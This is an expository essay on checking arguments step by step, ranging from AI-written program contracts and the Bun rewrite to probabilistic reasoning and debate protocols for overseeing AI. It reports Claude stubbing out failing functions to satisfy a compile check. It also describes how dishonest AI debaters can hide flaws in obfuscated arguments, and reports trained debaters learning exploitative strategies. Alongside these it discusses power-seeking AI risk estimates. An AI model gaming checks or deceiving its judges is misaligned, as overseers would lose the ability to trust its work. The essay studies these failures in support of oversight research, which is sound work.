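Xu and colleagues compare their results with success rates above 58% on single-function tests, and conclude that the models have a basic inability to reason across functions. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In DafnyBench, one of the single-function tests, models had to restore loop invariants and other hints rather than contracts, and the new programs needed several times as many such annotations. A fairer comparison would have used single functions of the same difficulty with their contracts removed.

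The way Xu and colleagues made the benchmark suggests another explanation. They had Claude 4 Sonnet write the verified Dafny programs piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections based on the verifier's messages, and it succeeded in 564 of 1,200 attempts. When the same model had to restore the deleted contracts, it managed only 3.3% of the programs in eight attempts. The tasks were not identical, and the benchmark contains only programs on which the first process had worked. Still, the model could clearly produce contracts that fitted together when it could revise them.

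In a newer test, Ye and colleagues built 43 Lean projects from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. People fixed the interfaces and reviewed every specification, and the agents had 90 minutes to write the code and the proofs. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight.

The unfinished specifications tended to need the same few missing facts about the whole project. Specifications that referred to several modules were only slightly harder than others. Agents had more trouble when a proof needed a long chain of supporting lemmas. Success rates across the other test runs fell from about 84% for specifications that needed no such lemmas to about 51% for those that needed chains of four or more.

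Success also fell as dependencies became deeper in *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which contains 500 proof tasks from existing Lean projects. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which uses systems written in Rust, stronger models had a smaller drop. On tasks whose original proofs had used supporting lemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 57%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 92% to 87%.

Lin and colleagues went back to having AI write the contracts, but let the agents negotiate. Each function has its own agent, which starts work immediately by guessing the contracts of the functions it calls. The guesses then have to agree with the contracts that the other agents publish. Conflicts take three forms:

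- A function promises too little, and its caller asks for a stronger postcondition.
- A function requires too much, and its caller asks for a weaker precondition.
- A caller cannot guarantee what the function legitimately needs, and has to require more of its own callers.

A single change can spread through many functions in both directions. Prove2Me avoids this by making published statements permanent. Lin and colleagues instead let contracts change until the contracts agree with one another, and the verifier rechecks whatever the changes affect. With this method, agents took hours to rule out nearly all potential runtime errors, such as division by zero or invalid memory access, in a 20,000-line program that reads security certificates. Experts had earlier needed months.

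The agents could write these contracts because the goal was fixed in advance. "No runtime errors" means the same thing for every program, and the function contracts are only steps toward it, like intermediate lemmas that nobody needs to audit. The result does not show that the program reads certificates correctly.

The contracts also have to be precise. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to summarise functions in ordinary prose and then look for memory errors using the summaries. On one set of tests, this reduced false positives from 153 to 96 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but increased them from 63 to 137 with a smaller Qwen model. If a summary omits a condition, there is no verifier to catch the mistake, and later steps can amplify it.

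### A million tests and 19 regressions

Most software has no formal contracts, and its developers rely on tests. Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines in the language Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how its creator had Claude translate it into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, at a cost of about $165,000 at public prices. (Bun belongs to Anthropic.)

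The agents divided the work by file. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, without seeing the author's reasoning and with instructions to find faults in it. Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked for both the old and new versions. The tests make more than a million checks on each platform. All of these checks passed before Sumner merged the new code, and nobody had skipped or deleted a test.

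Users and developers later found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked that an operation had returned the right result. Zig always carries out the operation, but Rust removes the whole line, including the operation, from the version that users receive. Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent had left in place, which reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

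A test checks particular inputs, whereas a proof of a postcondition covers every input the precondition allows. Trying to prove that the new code behaved like the old would have exposed these regressions. But 19 regressions is a small number for a million-line change, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Tests were a sensible choice here, since nobody had a formal specification of Bun and writing one would have been an enormous job.

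Tests would be a poor defence against a dishonest contributor, who could write code that passes every test and misbehaves on some other input. Even without bad intentions, agents may satisfy a check in the wrong way. When Sumner asked for everything to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions to the reviewers.

One part of the rewrite did use local proofs. Rust's compiler checks each function using only the declared types of the functions it calls, and these types include rules about which code may use a piece of memory and for how long. If every function passes, the program cannot use memory after releasing it, which had been a common cause of crashes in Bun. Programmers can bypass these rules in blocks marked `unsafe`, which contain about 4% of the new code. Reviewers can find these blocks by searching for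 the word, much as Lean users search for `sorry`.

### Who writes the specification

Memory safety and the absence of runtime errors are easy to divide among components because the rules are the same for every program, and the language's designers have already written them. Requirements on what a particular program computes can also be divided, as sorting and searching show, but somebody has to decide what the program is for. Secrecy and timing need a plan for the whole system before anyone can write useful contracts for its parts.

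AI agents can write many of the intermediate contracts, provided that a verifier connects them to a goal that people have read. That goal is usually longer than a mathematical one. One line is enough to state Fermat's Last Theorem but not to specify what an operating system should do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich specified only a handful of commands, and their instructions to the agents were still about three times as long as their paper.

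*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives another indication of how much people may have to read. A Galois researcher used Claude to formalise a theory of concurrent programs. More than 60% of the resulting Lean code was definitions, and Lean could not check whether they were the right ones. The most serious mistakes were conceptual and caused no error message. Claude wrote them into its comments and later relied on them.

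Ye and colleagues partly addressed the problem of bad specifications in a test that let agents submit a proof that no program satisfies a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. They cannot expose a specification that is satisfiable but wrong, such as a sorting contract that allows a list of zeros as output.

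## Why steps that are only probable do not add up in the same way

Local checking works in Lean because every proof either passes or fails the check. Outside mathematics, people can often show only that a step is very likely. Evidence lacks several properties of deduction that let people combine separately checked steps.

### Small doubts add up

The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how much uncertainty a valid argument passes from its premises to its conclusion. His basic result, which Patrick Suppes proved first according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), is:

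uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of each premise's chance of being false.

If every premise is certain, their uncertainties sum to zero however many premises there are. But with twenty premises at 99% each, the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 80% probable, and with a hundred, that guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

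The bound describes the worst case, but long arguments are unreliable in ordinary cases too. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems. If each were 99.9% reliable and their errors were independent, the chance that all were right would be 0.999²⁹⁵¹¹, or about 1.5 in 10 trillion. To raise that chance to 99%, people would need a check that is wrong only about once in three million steps.

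An argument can avoid this if it does not need all of its premises to be true. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 1,000 people all say they are Democrats, and each report has a 2% chance of being wrong. Given only these figures, the probability that all 1,000 are Democrats could be zero. But "more than 900 are Democrats" is false only if at least 100 reports are wrong. On average 20 are wrong, so the probability that 100 or more are wrong is at most 20%, and the conclusion has a probability of at least 80%.

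In general, the bound on a conclusion's uncertainty is found by dividing each premise's uncertainty by the size of the smallest group that includes it and whose removal would make the argument fail, then adding the results. In the survey that group has 100 members, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.02/100 = 0.2. A lemma in a blueprint usually has only one proof, so the theorem's proof fails if any node below it is removed. This is harmless when every node is certain, but an argument from evidence needs enough support to hold even if some of its premises are false.

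### The lottery and the preface

Once a lemma in a blueprint has a complete proof, anyone can use it together with any other proved lemma. Suppose the organisers of an uncertain argument accepted every statement with a probability of at least 99% on the same terms.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the problem with such rules in 1961. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 99%, so the organisers accept it, and likewise for every other ticket. Together these statements mean that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. A stricter threshold does not help, because the same thing happens in a lottery with more tickets.

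David Makinson noticed a related puzzle. An author can reasonably believe every claim in a book and also reasonably write in the preface that some errors must remain. If the book contains 1,000 independent claims and each is 99.5% certain, the chance that all of them are true is less than 1%.

Kyburg concluded that people who accept each of two statements need not accept the statement that both are true, and he called the habit of always combining them "conjunctivitis". He objected to the alternative of refusing to believe anything uncertain, because people would then have almost no beliefs about the world.

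Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, also discusses a "quick and dirty" approach that has appealed to some computer scientists. They treat a conclusion as fully believed once its probability passes the threshold, and drop it only when forced to. A green node in a blueprint for an uncertain argument would work this way. Makinson considers the approach too coarse when people can keep track of probabilities. Such a blueprint would therefore have to record a probability for each node, and recalculate the probabilities of the nodes that depend on it whenever it changed.

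### Support does not pass along a chain

Lean can build a proof of A → C from proofs of A → B and B → C, but evidence cannot always be combined in this way.

If you draw a card from an ordinary pack of 52, the chance that it is the ace of spades is 1/52. Learning that the card is black raises that chance to 1/26, so it is evidence for the ace of spades. The ace of spades is certainly an ace. But learning that the card is black is no evidence that it is an ace, because the chance of an ace was 4/52 before and is 2/26 now, and both equal 1/13. Each black ace is now twice as likely, but the two red ones are ruled out.

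Evidence can even make a conclusion less likely when each step towards it holds. If you learn that the card is black and is not the ace of clubs, the chance of the ace of spades rises to 1/25, while the chance of an ace falls from 1/13 to 1/25. A reviewer who checked separately that the evidence supports the ace of spades, and that the ace of spades is an ace, would find nothing wrong with either step.

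A more careful rule avoids this reversal by still taking A into account in the second step. Under this rule, if A makes B likely, and A and B together make C likely, then A makes C likely. Makinson points out that this rule also fails when "likely" means having a probability above a fixed threshold. If both links have a probability of 90%, the probability of C given A is only guaranteed to be at least 81%. With seven such links, the guaranteed minimum falls below 50%.

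### New facts can defeat a good inference

If Lean has accepted a proof of C → S, then S still follows from C when any further assumption is added. New information cannot make a valid proof invalid, though it can show that the theorem is useless or that its statement is not the intended one.

An inference from evidence is defeasible, which means that a new fact can overturn it even though nobody made a mistake. Suppose 1,000 birds live on an island, and all of them can fly except ten penguins. If all you know about an animal there is that it is a bird, the probability that it can fly is 99%. If you then learn that it is a penguin, the probability falls to zero. The first inference was still good, and rereading it would not have revealed any error.

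Adams and Levine give the example of a falling barometer, which is a good reason to expect a change in the weather if you know what barometers measure, but not if you don't. Whether a step is reasonable therefore depends on what else the reasoner knows at the time. Unlike the kernel checking a lemma, a reviewer checking an inference from evidence needs every relevant fact that anyone has.

A probable step can be defeated by a fact it leaves out, which matters most when the contributor is untrusted. A dishonest contributor can submit a step in which every sentence is true and well supported, but omit the one fact that would defeat it. In Lean, a proof that omits something it needs fails.

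### Errors with a shared cause

Suppose three people each report on a question, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and you believe the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Adams and Levine calculate that in the worst case it is wrong 15% of the time. This happens when errors always come in pairs, so the two wrong reports outvote the correct one.

The reports look the same in both cases, so people have to establish by other means whether the errors are independent. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it looks like pure logic but is trustworthy only because of an unstated assumption that errors are independent.

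Shared causes do not always do harm. The effect depends on whether an argument needs all of its steps or has several checks of the same step:

| | Errors independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps, each 99% reliable: chance that all are right | 82% | 99% |
| Three reviewers, each missing 10% of errors: chance that all miss an error | 0.1% | 10% |

The top row helps explain why a long Lean proof remains trustworthy even though the kernel might have a bug. A 0.1% chance that a bug has let a false step through counts once for the whole proof, not 29,511 times. The bottom row shows why a second kernel adds little if it has the same bug as the first.

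### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) uses six premises to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true. The chance that all six are true is then exactly the product of the six numbers, whether or not the premises are independent.

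Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and give their own numbers. They included the forecaster Eli Lifland and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose six figures are in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* A group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting, did the same. Carlsmith reported their medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

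| By 2070, assuming the rows above | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 75% | 90% | 58% |
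| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Direct overall estimate | 5% | 30% | Over 77% | 1% |

These forecasts are several years old but still a good test of the method. Splitting the argument into premises shows where people disagree. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three, which a single overall estimate would not have shown.

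It also shows how moderate disagreements multiply. Lifland's probability is at most twice Carlsmith's on each premise, but his product is six times as large. In the twelve published reviews from outside the superforecaster group, overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and estimates for the fifth premise alone ranged from less than 1% to 95%. Lean can settle a dispute over a lemma, but no similar check exists for these estimates.

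A reviewer also cannot judge these premises in isolation. To estimate the fifth, a reviewer has to imagine a world in which people have built the systems, AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and governments have presumably reacted. The sixth is partly a question of ethics.

Carlsmith did not put much weight on the figures. His low and high estimates for the premises gave products from about 1% to 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and by May 2022 it had risen above 10%. He also noted that the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could occur even if one of the premises were false. The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

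### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, objects to this style of argument. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage and concluded that Trump's overall chance was about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets implied 74%.

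Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and identifies three mistakes behind it:

- People do not change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so adding more stages pushes the result towards zero.

The first mistake is to ignore causes that the stages share. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate, who would pass each stage with a probability of 95%, and that otherwise his chance at each was 50%. At the start, his chance of passing any single stage is 54.5%. Multiplying that figure across six stages gives 2.6%, but the correct chance of passing all six is 8.8%, because a candidate who passes the early stages is probably a strong one. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 64%.

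The third mistake can be just as large. If somebody divides an event with a 90% chance into twenty stages, the probabilities of the stages must average about 99.5%. A cautious person who never gives a stage more than 95% will get at most 36% for the whole event.

Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith. If people try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n stages, their overall estimate will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares suspects it came mostly from the method. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent.

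Soares also shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether the list gives conditions for survival or for catastrophe. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers are competent and careful (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%, whereas Carlsmith's premises suggested about 95%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without meeting all three conditions. That is a fair answer, but others had made the same objection to his own list.

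The programmer Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of whether cryonics, freezing dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman points out that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well. He agrees that this is hard to imagine fully. But businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total.

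Carlsmith adds that a short argument can hide how much it assumes. To judge a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should consider each part. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument where its uncertainties are separate, and to make any shared cause its own premise. For Silver's forecast, that premise would have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

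Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate them well enough. The superforecasters' direct estimate was five times the product of their medians, which fits Yudkowsky's complaint. But the median for each premise may come from a different person, so their product need not match the group's overall view. Yudkowsky and Kaufman each offer only a few examples. In Kaufman's best case, a business can count what happened at every step and correct its estimates, an advantage that Carlsmith's case lacks.

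### When local checks still limit the error

Adams's bound remains useful for short arguments. It holds whether or not errors are independent, so organisers who want to be 95% sure of a conclusion can divide the remaining 5% chance of error among the premises. Ten premises can have 0.5% each, but a hundred can have only 0.05% each, a limit few judgements about the world can meet. Calculations and deductions that a machine has checked use almost none of the 5%, so organisers can leave nearly all of it for the factual premises.

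If the budget is too strict, organisers can try to show that the conclusion would still be supported if some steps failed, or work out how the errors are related. Both require somebody to look at several steps at once. Carlsmith's conditional estimates are one way to do this, and stating a shared cause as a separate premise is another.

These calculations cover only the considerations on the list. Lean detects a missing step, but checking the stated reasoning does not reveal a missing fact about the world. Checking the Ariane 4 engineers' reasoning more closely would not have revealed that Ariane 5 would fly differently. Someone has to search for such facts with the whole argument in mind, and can never be sure of having found them all. Experiments would have to test whether people who see only one part of an argument can notice that something is missing (see *Informal arguments judged one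 step at a time*).

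## Informal arguments judged one step at a time

Most arguments are in ordinary language, which Lean's kernel cannot check. A person or a language model could instead judge whether each step follows, but that judgment must not depend on whether the conclusion is welcome.

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s gets the right answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid because crossing out both 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* (2018) defines a locally valid step in mathematics as one that, in general, produces only true statements from true statements. Yudkowsky wants people to apply a similar standard to arguments about facts and policy, and to object to bad arguments even when they like the conclusions.

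The kernel meets this standard automatically because it applies the same rules to every theorem, but people find it hard to meet. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three experiments in which people judged political arguments more by their prior beliefs about the topic than by the arguments' quality.

One possible remedy is factored cognition, in which organisers split a question among many workers who each see only a small part of it. A worker who judges a single step without knowing its purpose has less reason to favour one verdict. The method might also let people check arguments too long or too specialised for any of them to follow as a whole.

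### Ought's film reviews

The non-profit research organisation Ought tested local checking on informal arguments in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim either way, using subclaims supported by short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine the argument.

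Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotes. Others estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed, which is also the rule for a blueprint.

Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. For 49 arguments with subclaims, the step-by-step method gave the right verdict on 34, or 69%. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data. Accuracy was 59% with another pass mark, which required three-quarters of the judgments on each step to be above 50%. Calling every claim false would have been right 51% of the time.

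When the judges accepted a false claim, they had usually missed a gap in the argument. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument connected the excitement to the politics. The opposing expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review.

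Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was calling adults immature. The evidence that they were adults was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and rebuttals were limited to 200. A judge who saw only the quotes had good reason to accept the claim, even though the full review contradicted it.

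Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A review's two-paragraph description of a film's scenes may show that the film is avant-garde without using the word, but no short quote conveys the scenes' combined effect.

The experiment was small and exploratory. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the arguments. Each argument had only about four steps, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought later turned from human judges to language models and built Elicit, a tool that helps people search and summarise research papers.

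### Flaws that neither side can find

Ought's judges could check every step because the arguments were short. For longer arguments, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question. One breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other attacks one of them. The debate continues on that subclaim alone until a person can judge what is left. The judge follows only one path through the argument, so an honest debater has to know which subclaim to attack.

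*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters had several tricks, and most of them had a remedy. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. With AI debaters, an organiser can prevent this by saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no information about the later debate and so cannot choose the most convenient meaning.

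Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so there must be a flaw, but neither can find it.

A small example is the question of whether 91 is prime. If it were, a theorem of Fermat's (not his last) says that 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. This calculation does not reveal a factor. A dishonest debater who maintains that 91 is prime can argue as follows:

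1. If 91 were not prime, some number from 2 to 9 would divide it.
2. No number from 2 to 5 divides it.
3. No number from 6 to 9 divides it.

The honest debater knows from the remainder that one of the last two steps must be false, and can find out which by trying eight divisions. (The third is false, because 7 × 13 = 91.)

But Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The same argument now covers about 10³⁰⁸ possible factors. The honest debater can still show that the number is not prime but has to guess which half of the range contains a factor. The dishonest debater then splits that half in two, and so on. The honest debater would need about 1,000 correct guesses in a row to reach the false statement, because after one wrong guess everything the dishonest debater says is true.

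A judge might recognise this particular trick, since nobody could have tried so many factors. Barnes and Christiano could not find a similar giveaway in the physics arguments. A dishonest debater builds such an argument by adding subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After ten of these, a debater defending a wrong answer has about five false statements to build on but doesn't know which they are.

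An honest debater may also need a long argument that a single error would invalidate. The dishonest debater can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater does with an obfuscated argument. The two cases look much the same to the judge.

Lean avoids the problem because the kernel checks every step. Nobody could prove the false claim that no number from 6 to 9 divides 91, so that node would stay open. Barnes and Christiano conclude that without such a checker, people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either small or robust enough that only many errors would make it wrong.

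### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier task. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, only to express reasonable uncertainty about where it is. A prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, are AI systems with similar abilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
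2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. These imply a new probability for the original claim. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they repeat the process with that subclaim.
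6. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

The possible gains and losses grow from round to round, so Bob cannot profit by lying early and telling the truth later.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one, which implies that the original claim is false. Alice could gain by choosing the false subclaim, but she does not know which it is. She will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, he will probably be off by one point in the next round.

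Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who can answer all of her subclaims, and whose argument is stable, can expect at least a certain positive reward in this game whatever Bob does. They also prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average gain from wrong answers negligible. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few.

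An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and an argument concludes that most of the studies do. That conclusion would be wrong only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. The calculation is the same as for the telephone survey of Democrats in the previous section.

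If an argument needs all of its subclaims, however, ρ equals their number. The honest reward then shrinks in proportion to the number of steps in the full argument, and debate has no advantage over checking every step. A true argument that is less stable than the rules allow loses, just as obfuscated arguments do. The protocol therefore does not help the long honest arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a true argument the safer mistake. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

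An early version of their paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. In the corrected version, from July 2026, they also thank Lean for not accepting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Later versions and tests

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, and the right strategy for Bob depends on what Alice does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then choose a subclaim to examine further, or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once.

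Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion, when most of the 99 do not. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she had claimed only 50, a single false report could have changed the result, and his chance might have been one in 50. The rules prevent her from making an argument that a single false report could overturn.

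With three levels of this kind, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final subclaims. Bob's chance of reaching a false one is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, so about 290 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only for verdicts can do fundamentally better. As before, the method saves no work on a mathematical proof that needs all its steps.

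These theorems are about ideal players, and they don't show that real models can be trained to play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. Larger models stood in for the human judge. The two copies settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou do not think the model's size fully explains this. But a model with a billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, and this one sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

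Results for simpler forms of debate are more encouraging. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped more, but only when the weaker model acting as judge was already good enough. One successful pairing had Gemini 3.1 Pro as the debater and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

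### Models that check proofs in prose

Models are now cheap enough to run that organisers can ask one to check every step of an argument, so they do not need a debate to choose which steps to check. Mathematical proofs in ordinary prose are a good test of this method, because experts can usually agree on whether a step is wrong.

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs that paired each sentence with a Lean version of the same step. Lean checked the formal steps, and a second model separated mathematical errors from slips in the Lean code. The first wrong step and everything after it counted as incorrect. The researchers then asked four commercial models to label the steps of 200 proofs from the prose alone. Claude Opus 5 labelled every step correctly in 80% of the proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 78%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 75% and Claude Sonnet 5 in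 72%.

All four models made mistakes on the same 26 proofs. If their errors had been independent, they would probably have all failed on at most one. The models may share blind spots, but some of the labels are also wrong, since a Lean step can fail even when the mathematics is sound. When Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, it judged 13 of them correct and justified. Opus 5 was one of the four models tested, so its review is not independent evidence.

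Human labels avoid this problem. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides human labels for 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used these solutions to test whether models could tell a fully correct solution from a flawed one. Fable 5.1 did best, with its accuracies on correct and flawed solutions averaging 86%.

Research papers are harder to check. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. They had a model rewrite each paper as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language. The model then checked each module on its own, assuming that the results cited in it were correct. The researchers compare the resulting graph of modules to a Lean blueprint.

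This worked better than asking the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, to read the whole paper, but it still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight attempts. It also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may have been real mistakes the authors had not noticed.

One of their examples, from a competition problem, shows how the rewriting helps. The proof established that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, a reader may remember the earlier result as stronger than it was. In a module, the exact statement is next to the proof that cites it, so the checker can compare them.

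In tests on competition problems, the model did worse when it graded the original steps one at a time than when it graded the rewritten steps, whether or not it could also see the full solution. Ordinary steps leave out premises that the reader is supposed to remember, and the rewriting puts them back.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Expert referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. With each proof divided into modules, the model found 66% of the errors in a single attempt, and 77% of the errors it reported matched ones the referees had found. When it read each proof as a whole, it found 54%, and about the same share of its reports matched.

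Stricter checkers miss fewer errors but reject more good proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) had an AI agent write out each step in more detail and state where every fact came from. The agent rejected all ten flawed proofs in a set of 21, while checking each proof as a whole caught eight. But it also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of those three relied on a fact that specialists take for granted, that a certain kind of group can be written as matrices. The proof did not state this, and the agent did not assume it. Lamport criticized Spivak's textbook proof for the same kind of omission. A set of 21 proofs can show what kinds of mistakes occur but is too small to show how common they are.

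### When a bad step means a wrong conclusion

A few incorrect steps can make many solutions incorrect. In *Hard2Verify*, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

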